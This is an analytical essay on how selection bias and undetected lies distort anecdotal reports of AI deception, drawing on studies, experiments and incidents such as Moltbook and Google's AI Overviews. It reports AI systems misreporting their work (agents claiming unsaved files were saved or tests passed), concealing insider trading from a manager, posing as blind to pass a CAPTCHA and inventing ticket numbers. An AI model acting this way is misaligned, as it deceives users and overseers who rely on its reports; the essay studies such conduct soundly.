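# Selection Bias and Undetected Lies in Anecdotal Reports of AI Deception

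## How an instance of AI deception becomes a public report

Much of what the public knows about AI deception comes from anecdotes in chatbot screenshots, forum complaints, app reviews, and news stories. These anecdotes are prone to *selection bias*, the distortion that arises when the cases people see differ systematically from the cases that occur. Medicines regulators that invite patients to report side effects face the same problem. But deception is especially hard to learn about from voluntary reports, because when it works, the person who could report it doesn't know they were deceived.

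A typical anecdote of this kind appeared on X in early 2026. A user was working with a coding agent, a program in which a language model (here Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) writes code, runs commands and edits files on someone's behalf. The agent told the user that it had saved some files to disk, but the material existed only in the model's context window, the limited span of text that the model can draw on at any one time. The user asked twice for verification, and the agent confirmed that the work was complete. Then the software compacted the context, replacing older text with a shorter summary to free up room, and the data was lost. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of posts on X, lists the episode as an example of strategic deception.

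For the episode to end up in that list, deception, or something resembling it, had to occur. The user had to notice it, interpret it as deception and post about it. Other people may have shared the post, and then a researcher had to find it and count it. Cases drop out at each step, and some steps also add cases that were never deception.

### Falsehood, deception and lie

The chain starts with an *event*, which is one actual occurrence of deception in use, whether or not anyone notices it. The user here certainly received a false statement, but that alone doesn't show that an event occurred. Much of the confusion about anecdotes comes from treating three different words as interchangeable.

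A *falsehood* is a false statement by an AI system, whatever caused it. *Deception* is behaviour that produces a false belief in someone and that was selected, learned or chosen because it does. A *lie* is a statement that the system internally represents as false but makes anyway so that someone will believe it. "Lie" is the narrowest of the three terms and the hardest to justify from the system's behaviour alone.

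An example from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, separates falsehood from deception. A model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety, and the claim is false. Perhaps the model had no good information and produced a plausible sentence. Perhaps it had access to the unfavourable evidence, but training had rewarded agreement with users, and this user evidently liked the supplement. Or perhaps it was pursuing some objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that a rosy view of the supplement would serve. The words on the screen are identical in every case. Plain ignorance gives a falsehood and no deception, while the engagement objective gives deception. The agreeable model is harder to place, and the answer depends on whether training kept the habit because people believed the pleasant answers or merely because they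 enjoyed the agreement. (Shi and colleagues call all of these deception, since they use the word for any output that systematically induces false beliefs. Some disagreement about how common AI deception is may really be disagreement about which definition the speaker has in mind.)

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and hides the trade. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the machine selects concealment for its effect on what anyone believes.

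Deception doesn't require a lie, or even a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses a case in which John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. The coding agent could have misled the user in a similar way by replying that no save had failed. If it had never attempted a save, the reply would have been true, and the user would still have lost the data.

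Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, which a user can rarely see in an AI system. Someone who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if there are none. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be there, so the prisoner lied even though what he said was true. Experimenters can partly control for what a model knows, but a user looking at a single conversation cannot. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) counts a false answer as a lie only if the model can answer the question correctly and has an instruction or incentive to mislead.

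Philosophers usually define lying by the speaker's belief and intention, and many of them require intention for deception as well. People dispute whether language models have either, so the definitions above refer instead to what a system represents and what keeps a behaviour going. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, similarly leaves intentions aside and defines deception by whether a system's signals lead someone to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind focus on a stricter category, strategic deception, where a system acts because of the effect on someone's beliefs, as a poker player does when bluffing. They contrast the bluff with the stick insect, whose shape fools predators without any decision by the insect, and with the opossum, which plays dead by instinct.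 The broader definition covers all three, since each behaviour persists because it fools someone.

That breadth seems right for reading anecdotes, because an anecdote can't show whether a behaviour was a reflex or a plan. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. To find out whether the dog is trying to influence what its owner believes or has just learned that whining opens doors, an observer would have to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. A screenshot of an AI system records only one occasion, so it can't show what the system would have done on another.

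The post about the unsaved files fits three explanations. The model may have lost track of which commands it had run and wrongly represented the save as done, in which case its statement was only a falsehood. Training may have favoured confident reports of finished work because the graders believed them, in which case the statement was deception, even if reflexive. Or the model may have represented the files as unsaved and said otherwise so that the user would believe they were saved, in which case it lied. The repeated confirmation doesn't settle the question, because a model that mistakenly took the files to be saved would have confirmed it just as readily. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that scheming (their term for the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer doesn't share) is difficult to establish in any individual incident.

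### From the event to the count

The *detection probability* is the chance that, if an event occurs, the person on the receiving end notices it. In the files case, asking the agent had revealed nothing, and the user noticed because the data vanished while it still mattered. If the user had copied the material elsewhere before the compaction, or had stopped needing it, they would have kept believing the false confirmation indefinitely. This was an easy case because "The files are on the disk" is a *checkable claim*, one that the user can test with knowledge, records or consequences available to them, here by opening a folder.

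A user who notices something wrong has to decide whether to call it deception or something else, such as a bug. *Antigravity bug*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, reports as a bug behaviour very similar to the case of the unsaved files. Google's coding tool, Antigravity, displayed a set of changes and a banner stating that all the verification tests had passed. The operator accepted the changes, ran six independent checks on the machine, and found none of the changes on the disk. One file that the tool had supposedly modified had last changed about two weeks earlier.

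Similar behaviour therefore ended up in a list of deceptions in one case and in a bug forum in the other. Public reports of deception can miss real cases that users took for glitches and include glitches that users took for lies. Telling them apart is hard for specialists too. Smith and colleagues argue that apparent deception in the wild is often at least as hard to label as the artificial kind, because there are more rival explanations to rule out.

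A *report* is a public account of a supposed event, such as a screenshot, a complaint or a news story. In a *false report*, no deception occurred, and someone faked, staged or exaggerated the event, or described an ordinary error. The *reporting probability* is the chance that someone makes a noticed event public. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to be low. Many people who run into odd behaviour never post about it. Confidentiality may prevent developers inside companies from sharing transcripts, and less technical users may not realise that what they saw was worth mentioning. The people who do post also choose what to show, so they usually leave out some of the surrounding conversation.

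When people repeat a report, they create more posts about the same event. In the X study, one story about an agent that deleted a user's emails accounts for 112 posts over 17 days. A reader who sees a few dozen of them could easily conclude that agents often delete users' emails. Retelling can also remove any doubts the original poster expressed.

In the last step, a researcher or journalist counts the reports, choosing where to look, what to accept and which accounts describe the same episode. A rule that admits only posts with a transcript excludes true stories told without one, while a looser rule lets in more false reports. Either rule produces a number of reports, perhaps with the duplicates removed, but most people want to know the *rate* for a stated system, period and kind of use. The rate is the number of events divided by the *denominator*, which is the number of interactions in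 which deception could have occurred. For the unsaved files, a sensible denominator would be the number of times in some period that the model, in that coding agent, told a user what work it had done, and nobody can get that number from a post on X.

### What each kind of report carries as evidence

A screenshot or shared transcript shows what the system wrote. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider shared chat links, which open a copy of the conversation on the provider's own site, more reliable than screenshots because users can't doctor them. But a genuine link may omit part of the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user can share a single response on its own, and a link from a personal account leaves out later messages unless the user updates it. A reader might therefore see a false claim but miss an earlier request for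 role play or a later correction. Links are anonymous by default, which makes it harder to question the user. A link from a company workspace opens only for eligible members of that workspace, so a good deal of professional use can't reach the public this way.

One advantage of screenshots is that they can capture agents working outside a chat window, such as in a command line. The poster also often explains what was happening. That explanation is useful, but it repeats the user's interpretation, so readers shouldn't treat it as a second piece of evidence.

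Even a complete and authentic transcript often can't show that the system's statement was false. In the files case, the conversation contains a claim about a disk, but the evidence against the claim is on the disk. A complaint can do better than a screenshot by including evidence from outside the conversation. The Antigravity operator, for example, listed file dates, missing files and the absence of new entries in the project's version history. Most complaints are far less thorough, and an app review may be just a star rating and an angry sentence, leaving the reader with only the user's word.

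A press story can contain more information than either, since a journalist can interview the user, question the company and read court filings, but it may still not show that the AI was deceptive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite a lawsuit, reported by Reuters, alleging that a chatbot validated a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide. Even if a court upheld the allegation in full, that would not settle whether the chatbot internally represented those beliefs as false. News stories also reach the public only after someone has judged them newsworthy, which favours novelty, emotion, a human story and measurable harm. The main public databases of AI incidents draw heavily on the news, so they favour the same kinds of story.

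Three claims about public reports follow from this process, all plausible but in need of support from cases and numbers. First, striking cases are over-represented, because people are more likely to post, share and publish a dramatic event than a dull one. Second, many lies are never reported because nobody notices them, and the lies people catch may be unrepresentative of the ones they miss. Third, a count of reports does not yield a rate, however carefully someone compiles it, because it includes false reports, omits an unknown number of events and has no denominator. Getting a rate requires a different method, *log-based measurement*, in which researchers estimate it from a sample of recorded conversations chosen without regard to whether anyone complained.

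## Reports that do not show deception: errors, chatbot confessions and faked screenshots

False reports arise in several ways. Often the system made an ordinary error and the user called it a lie. In other cases the user asked for the behaviour and left the request out of the post, or someone doctored the image. A few of the best-known stories were laboratory experiments that people retold as real-world events. A check that exposes one of these problems can miss another. For example, confirming that a transcript is authentic rules out a doctored image but not an ordinary error.

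### Ordinary errors that users call lies

Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected about 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps with AI features, posted between January 2022 and December 2024. They kept the reviews containing words such as "chatbot" or "answer", about 350,000, and searched those for phrases that suggest a false or senseless output, such as "made up", "wrong info" and "bot is lying", which left about 20,000. Two researchers read 1,000 of these and found that 350 contained a clear report of a *hallucination*, the usual term for false or nonsensical output that a language model presents as if it were sound.

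The paper puts the prevalence of hallucination reports at 1.75%, which is 350 divided by 20,000. But the annotators read only 1,000 reviews, so this calculation treats the 19,000 unread ones as if none of them reported a hallucination. Of the reviews that someone actually read, 35% did. Whether that share extends to the rest depends on how the researchers picked the 1,000, and the paper gives two incompatible descriptions. According to one, they drew reviews at random within each app category. According to the other, they took the 1,000 top-ranked reviews from an algorithm that gave points for suspicious phrases, angry wording and low star ratings. A random draw would imply about 7,000 hallucination reports among the 20,000, while a top-ranked draw would imply something between 350 and 7,000. (If the algorithm did pick the reviews, it also helps to explain why the confirmed reports averaged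 only 1.8 stars.)

Either way, these are shares of the reviews that matched a search for complaints about bad output, not of all reviews, let alone all conversations with an AI system.

The annotators also read only the reviews, not the conversations, so they could confirm that a user had reported a false output but not that the output was false. Most of what users described looks like malfunction. Factual errors made up 38% of the confirmed reports, nonsensical or irrelevant output 25%, and fabricated information 15%. The paper's examples include a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England, a poem made up of the word "cat" repeated ten times, and a picture of a dog with five legs. It's hard to see what false belief the dog picture would give a user. Fabricated sources are more plausible cases of deception because a reader might well believe they exist, but a model would also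 produce them if it had learned what citations look like without learning which ones exist.

### False answers from a model that favours the true one

The case for deception is stronger when the model plainly had the right information and still gave the wrong answer. Even then, the false answer may be an accident of how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a separate procedure, the sampler, picks one, usually with some randomness. The sampler can therefore pick a wrong token even when the model scored the right one higher.

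Shkolnikov tested how much this matters, using two models whose scores outsiders can read, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The experiment put a twenty-line equipment log into the model's context, so the model had the information it needed to answer correctly. It then asked a yes-or-no counting question, such as whether the log contained more than five warning entries when it contained seven. Before the sampler picked an answer, Shkolnikov compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" to see which answer scored higher.

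False answers appeared even where the model preferred the true one. They couldn't appear everywhere, because the sampler discards options with very low scores. It left the false answer within reach in 123 of 480 test states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those states about one sampled answer in five was false. (If that one-in-five figure holds for each model separately, the overall share of false answers comes to about 5% for Gemma and a little over 1% for Qwen.)

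Shkolnikov then replaced the model's choice with a random selector, which picked between the two fixed answers without access to the log or the model's scores. It returned the false answer about 53% of the time, although the model's scores favored the true one in most of the states. Someone reading only the transcripts would have seen a system that had the facts but misreported them about half the time.

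A screenshot of a false answer shows only one sample of the model's output, so it can't show whether the model strongly favoured that answer, slightly favoured it, or favoured the opposite. Even if the model did favour the false answer, it may have made a mistake, such as miscounting. A user would learn much more by asking the same question many times in fresh conversations. A sampler that discards low-scoring options can also hide that the model gave a false answer some weight.

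The log experiment doesn't show that most false statements in public screenshots are accidents of sampling. It used counting questions with one-word answers, which Shkolnikov chose because sampling can produce a false answer to them. One bad draw at the start of a reply could plausibly lead to a long, consistent false account, such as a description of tests that never ran, without many more unlucky draws, because an early draw can influence everything after it. In a separate guessing game, once a sampled option was in the conversation, the model stuck to it in about 99% of continuations. The log experiment didn't test whether long false accounts arise this way.

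### Chatbot confessions

Some posted transcripts end with the user accusing the chatbot of lying and the chatbot admitting it. The admission is weak evidence that the chatbot lied. The model writes "I lied to you" in response to an accusation, and training may have rewarded it for agreeing with users and apologising to them. It may also have no access to what caused its earlier output, because the text it can process doesn't record why it wrote those words.

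The guessing game shows that a model will readily report a choice it never made. Shkolnikov showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, which put the model in the same state each time, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. But when Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, it named one, and the answers were spread across the ten options. When asked for reasons, the models gave explanations that fitted whichever option they had named.

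The models could report a secret that did exist. For example, when the prompt stated in advance that the secret choice was number 8, they put about 99.9% of their answer probability on 8. But a reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether a secret existed.

Nobody accused the models of anything in this game, so applying the result to confessions is an inference, though it seems fair. A user who asks "Why did you lie to me?" is asking for a motive, and the model can supply one as easily as it supplied a reason for picking number 8. In principle, the model could base its answer on the earlier conversation, which is still in its context and might hold some trace of what produced the false statement. But a reader can't tell from the confession alone whether the model used such a trace.

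A chatbot's confession to lying can be weak evidence that it lied. In an invented example, users accuse a chatbot of lying 1,000 times, when it lied in 100 of these cases and made honest mistakes in the other 900. It confesses to lying in 90% of the cases where it lied and 80% of the cases where it made a mistake, which gives 90 true confessions and 720 false ones. A confession therefore raises the chance that it lied only from 10% to about 11% (90 in 810). The change will be small whenever the two confession rates are similar. A user can get some idea of how often a chatbot confesses falsely by accusing it of lying about something it got right. If it confesses to that too, its other confessions deserve little weight.

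A confession can still point to something worth checking. If a coding agent says it ran the tests and later admits that it didn't, the command history may confirm the admission. That history would then be the evidence, but it would show only that the earlier claim was false.

### Behaviour that people prompted or staged

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, screenshots were circulating of agents that had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and apparently invented a language that people couldn't follow. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". To people worried about AI systems secretly conspiring, the screenshots looked like real examples.

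People were behind much of what appeared on Moltbook. The Daily Dot reported that one X user posted screenshots showing how they had directed their own bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". According to Fortune (2026), the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 humans behind the site's 1.5 million supposed agents, and found that the site did not check whether an agent was an AI system or a simple script. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites a 404 Media investigation that found an exposed backend let people post as any agent. Li also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed on the platform.

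In a later Fortune (2026) article, Stewart described the content as probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and text that an AI system wrote on a topic a person had steered with a prompt. This last category is the hardest to assess, because the screenshot is a genuine record of AI output without the prompt. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of even the bot-written posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". If an owner tells a bot to announce a plot and readers believe the bot came up with it, the owner has deceived them.

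Li tried to measure the human share from the timing of posts. Agents on the site normally ran on a "heartbeat", waking every four hours or more to read and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompting it makes the gaps less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. An account with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.4. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

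Li then traced six viral themes to the first account that posted on each, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. Posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency started with accounts that posted irregularly. The manifestos against humanity started with an account of intermediate regularity. The manifestos' share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a shutdown of about 44 hours that forced owners to log their agents in again. Li takes the drop as a sign that the manifestos depended on people.

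These results are suggestive at best. The phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the site's own instructions to agents, also became almost four times rarer after the shutdown. That fall was steeper than those for Crustafarianism and the consciousness posts, so a fall alone doesn't show that humans wrote the posts. Li's timing scores also weren't significantly associated with promotional or scripted-sounding content, or with the owners' profiles. That leaves the shutdown as the main check on the method, but Li describes it inconsistently, writing in one place that the human-run accounts came back first and in another that the heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their owners re-engaged. The direct evidence, such as the bot owner who showed how the trick worked, is more convincing than the percentages.

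*Mind Viruses* (2026) examines a smaller episode that looked like an idea spreading by itself from agent to agent. Posts carried an invitation for any agent that read them to write in a particular section of the site, copy the invitation into all its future posts and save the rule in its memory. The timeline shows that seven accounts, posting at matching intervals and probably run by one person, produced the great majority of the posts. A few other agents followed the instructions, which is real AI behaviour, but they stopped when the seven accounts stopped, and there was no sign that the invitation spread from them to other agents.

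The debunking was soon exaggerated too. According to Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026), MIT Technology Review found that humans wrote the most dramatic posts. The same article quotes a technology executive who told his followers on X that the Review had confirmed that "posts on Moltbook were fake", without limiting the claim to the most dramatic ones.

### Doctored screenshots

In May 2024 Google gave all its US users AI Overviews, AI-written summaries in its search results. Many screenshots of ridiculous and dangerous answers soon appeared on social media. Google's response, *AI Overviews*, acknowledged that some overviews had been odd or inaccurate, but also reported "a very large number of faked screenshots". According to Google, the overviews in some of these screenshots, which gave dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, had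 never appeared.

The genuine errors weren't deception either. For the search "How many rocks should I eat?", the overview drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza came from a discussion forum. Google added that practically nobody had asked the question about rocks before the screenshots went viral, and that it had seen nonsensical searches "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". The screenshots therefore included both fakes and real mistakes, and some users had apparently been looking for mistakes.

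Google had an interest in saying that the worst examples were fake, and it didn't say how many were fake or estimate their share. It encouraged people who came across a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. But it had also made more than a dozen changes, including limits on when overviews appear, so failing to reproduce a result after those changes wouldn't show that an earlier screenshot was fake. Google did publish one rate: fewer than one in 7 million unique queries produced an overview that broke its content policies. Those policies concern harmful or obscene material, so the rate doesn't include overviews that were merely wrong.

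As with Moltbook, some of the doubt came from retellings. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* reported that Google had said most of the shared screenshots were fake, a much stronger claim than Google made. Screenshots are easy to alter, but a reader who assumes that every shocking screenshot is fake will sometimes be wrong too.

### Laboratory episodes retold as real events

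OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, published when the model was released in 2023, describes a test in which the model tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). The model posed as a blind person who needed help. The story later appeared in a New York Times article about how AI could destroy humanity, and readers could easily think that an AI system roaming the internet had tricked a stranger into letting it past a security check.

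*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher, not the model, suggested using TaskRabbit, and that the researcher browsed the web for the model because it couldn't. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie. Retellings tend to omit these details. The model may well have written a deceptive message, and that would be worth knowing. But it wrote the message in a test that people had set up and partly carried out themselves, so the story is a false report if it is counted as deception in ordinary use.

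Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, think that research on AI scheming relies too heavily on anecdotes. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her trainers took this to be a compound she had invented. But researchers hadn't worked out how often an apt combination would turn up by chance among all the signs the animals made. Excitement about ape language research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

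AI systems produce far more output than any chimpanzee, and many people are searching it for alarming examples. Summerfield and colleagues regard examples as useful for illustrating what a system can do, but they want each one to come with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances. They also hold that deception requires a system to mislead someone while keeping an accurate representation of the facts, and that researchers who can't establish this should be careful about calling a behaviour deception.

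The best defense of anecdotes is that one can serve as an existence proof. If a developer claims that its model always reports its work accurately, one authentic counterexample refutes the claim without any control condition or statistics. Similarly, if a model carries out a deception too elaborate to be a fluke, a single demonstration can show that the model is capable of it. A defender of anecdotes can still agree that controls and counts are needed to estimate how likely the model is to do this in ordinary use. It also seems unfair to blame researchers whenever a journalist drops the caveats from their work.

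This reply is sound, but it gives only limited support to public reports of deception. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. Someone would have to watch more points to find out whether the player cheats or just made a mistake. Similarly, one authentic transcript can refute the claim that a system never gives users false information. Refuting the claim that it never lies to them also requires ruling out error, unlucky sampling and a hidden prompt, which usually means seeing how the system behaves on other occasions.

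### Real lies dismissed as hallucinations

Dismissing an accusation of deception with "it's just hallucinating" is also a claim about causes. It implies that the chatbot didn't produce the falsehood because of its effect on the listener, and a screenshot can't establish that any more than it can establish a lie. The label can also hide real cases. The app-review study sorted its reports into seven types of hallucination and had no category for lies, so it would probably have classified a real lie reported by a reviewer as a factual error or fabricated information.

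Another of Shkolnikov's experiments shows how a falsehood can look like a mistake without being one. The model plays an automated trading system called Alpha, which receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. The tip is in the model's context, so "No" is false, but a user who saw only this exchange might reasonably guess that the model had lost track of the tip.

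Shkolnikov varied the prompt so that Amy either had already heard about the tip or knew only what Alpha told her. The report had no effect on the trading gains in either case. When Amy didn't know about the tip, Gemma's preference for the concealing answer was 33 percentage points higher and Qwen's was 13 points higher. If the models were simply losing track of a message, what Amy knew shouldn't make a difference.

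The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. A follow-up on how the prompt worded Amy's beliefs was inconclusive. Shkolnikov doesn't conclude that either model had a deceptive goal of its own, since the prompt supplied the role and the situation. But if deception is behaviour that persists because of the false beliefs it produces, sensitivity to the listener's ignorance should count as evidence of it.

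Users can sometimes run a rough version of this test. Someone who suspects a coding agent of lying about saved files could repeat the task many times in fresh sessions, telling the agent beforehand that they will check the folder. If false confirmations become much rarer, forgetfulness starts to look like a poor explanation, although the warning might also just make the agent more careful.

The direction of the errors is another clue. An agent that had merely lost track of its work should sometimes report that the save failed when it had succeeded, so an agent whose errors always make its work look finished deserves more suspicion. But this isn't conclusive either. Shkolnikov criticises a study for inferring deceptive intentions from lopsided errors on a reasoning task, because ordinary limits on a model's abilities can produce them too.

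## Why striking cases are over-represented

Even if every public report correctly identified a real case of deception, the reports together would still give a misleading picture, because dramatic events tend to be publicised more readily than dull ones. A user has to think the event is worth posting about, and other people have to think the post is worth sharing. To reach a wider public, the event may also need an editor who thinks it deserves a story or, if the developer saw it first, a developer willing to disclose it. However, developers also have reasons to keep their worst cases quiet.

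### How one event in a thousand can fill most of the posts

Suppose a million interactions with coding agents contain 1,000 false claims of finished work, such as a claim to have run tests that never ran, and one destructive act that the agent covers up, such as deleting a database and hiding the loss. Assume that all 1,001 count as deception and that users notice every one. If each false claim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a post, the expected number of posts about false claims is 0.1. If the destructive act has a 1 in 2 chance, the expected number of posts about it is 0.5. The destructive act is then about 0.1% of the cases of deception but about 83% of the expected posts (0.5 out of 0.6).

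Over a hundred million interactions, that comes to roughly 50 posts about data destruction and 10 about false claims. Someone reading all 60 could conclude that agents destroy data five times as often as they misreport their work, when misreporting is 1,000 times as common as destruction.

The ratio of striking to dull posts is the ratio of striking to dull events multiplied by the ratio of their reporting probabilities. In this example, striking events are 1/1,000 as common as dull ones but 5,000 times as likely to be reported, so there are five striking posts for every dull one, and striking posts make up 83% of the total. That share would be the same if users posted about both kinds of event ten times less often, so the distortion comes from unequal reporting rather than low reporting alone.

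These probabilities are invented, and the 83% depends heavily on them. If users posted about 1 in 1,000 false claims, destructive cases would make up 33% of posts, and at 1 in 100 they would make up about 5%. But even 5% is nearly 50 times their share of events.

Later filters multiply the ratio again. If people share posts about destruction twice as readily, destructive cases rise from 83% to 91% of what readers see. If editors then favour those cases by a factor of two, the share rises to 95%. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the route into a public incident database as a series of filters whose biases "compound multiplicatively".

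### The user's decision to post

A direct study of this filter would find people who had noticed an AI system deceiving them and compare the share who posted about it in dramatic and dull cases. The available evidence is less direct. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They treat the posts as a record of what users found "worth posting about" at the time. Earlier research on social media links that judgement to novelty and strong emotion. Posts about particular applications, such as programming, became a smaller share of the forum even as ChatGPT's user base grew. One explanation is that these uses had become too ordinary to mention, though some of the discussion may have moved to specialist forums.

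Dai and colleagues' most useful numbers come from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model to which some users had become attached. They counted 1,332 posts complaining about the change over the following week. At least 406 of these (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with the chatbot, such as using it for companionship or therapy. According to usage figures they cite, this kind of use accounts for just under 2% of ChatGPT messages. Anyone who estimated its share of usage from the complaints would have overestimated it by a factor of more than fifteen.

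None of this concerned deception, and the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the decision to post, because people who had lost a companion may have had more to complain about than people who used ChatGPT to draft emails. Still, a small group with strong feelings supplied almost a third of the complaints, and a person whose database has just disappeared probably has strong feelings too.

Who posts also affects which cases get reported. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts for accounts of harm from AI, and kept about 575,000. They warn that Reddit over-represents users who are young, male, American and highly educated, and call the posts "partial, distributed and noisy traces" of harm. Someone who gets a false claim from an AI about a software test is therefore more likely to be a person who posts on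 Reddit than someone who gets one about a pension.

Researchers' rules for excluding posts can make striking cases even more over-represented. Rowe and colleagues dropped posts of fewer than 50 words, and Dai and colleagues dropped posts with fewer than two comments. Both rules are sensible ways to remove junk. But a post that says only "it said it ran the tests and it hadn't" is nine words long and unlikely to start a discussion, while a user who has lost a month of work will probably write several paragraphs and get replies.

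### The audience's decision to share

The large studies of sharing concern news in general, not AI. The best known, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), traced about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets that starts from one tweet. About 3 million people took part, and six fact-checking organisations had already judged whether the rumours were true. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true stories, even after the researchers controlled for the original poster's number of followers, activity and account age.

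That result applies mostly to false reports, since it suggests that a faked or embellished story will spread faster than an accurate one. For real events, the finding about novelty is more relevant. The researchers compared rumours passed on by about 5,000 users with a sample of the tweets each user had seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more than true ones from what users had been reading, and the replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim that novelty caused the retweets, but the findings are consistent with that explanation.

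The rumour study had its own selection problem, because fact-checkers choose which rumours to check and may choose unusual ones. To test for this, three students independently judged 13,240 other cascades that no fact-checker had investigated. The results were nearly identical. Collections of AI anecdotes rarely include a similar check.

*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) examined emotional tone rather than truth. It matched 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post with about 579 million Facebook and Twitter posts. Negative articles got 91% more shares than other articles after controls for various article features. The effect was much larger on Facebook (98%) than on Twitter (34%). However, the paper cites earlier work with contrary results. In that work, positive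 tone predicted sharing of Dutch news better than negative tone did, and positive New York Times articles were more likely to make the "most emailed" list.

If these effects carry over to AI deception, sharing probably distorts the picture less on average than posting does, because a factor of two is small beside the factor of 5,000 in the worked example. That larger factor is invented, but it isn't absurd, since most people don't post about minor annoyances. The average understates how much sharing can distort the picture, however, because a few cascades account for much of what people see. In the Twitter study, the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. Someone who follows AI news casually will mostly see the few cases that went viral.

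### The editor's decision to publish

Editors have a reason to prefer alarming material because negative headlines attract more clicks, though the evidence again comes from general news. The website Upworthy used to show different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors and keep whichever did best. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed the 12,448 of 22,743 such experiments that met their criteria. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

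The headlines being compared belonged to the same story, so the difference must come from the wording and not from the events. The effect is small, since one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. The experiments also don't show which stories editors choose, and Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study of X posts collected nearly 700 incidents. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, described five of them individually. In one, Claude told Google's Gemini that a user had a hearing impairment so that Gemini would transcribe a video. In another, Gemini's visible reasoning about a rival model read like a jealous partner's ("Oh, so we're seeing other people now?"). In a third, Grok invented review queues and ticket numbers over several months. Apart from one case with an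 invented dataset, the article gave a single sentence to agents that falsely claimed to have finished their work. It did report that the deceptions were largely "low-stakes", but readers are more likely to remember Gemini's jealous-sounding reasoning.

Incident databases inherit these choices. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, and most contributors say they read an article about an incident and submit it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 of the database's incidents and found between 1 and 58 reports for each. They warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

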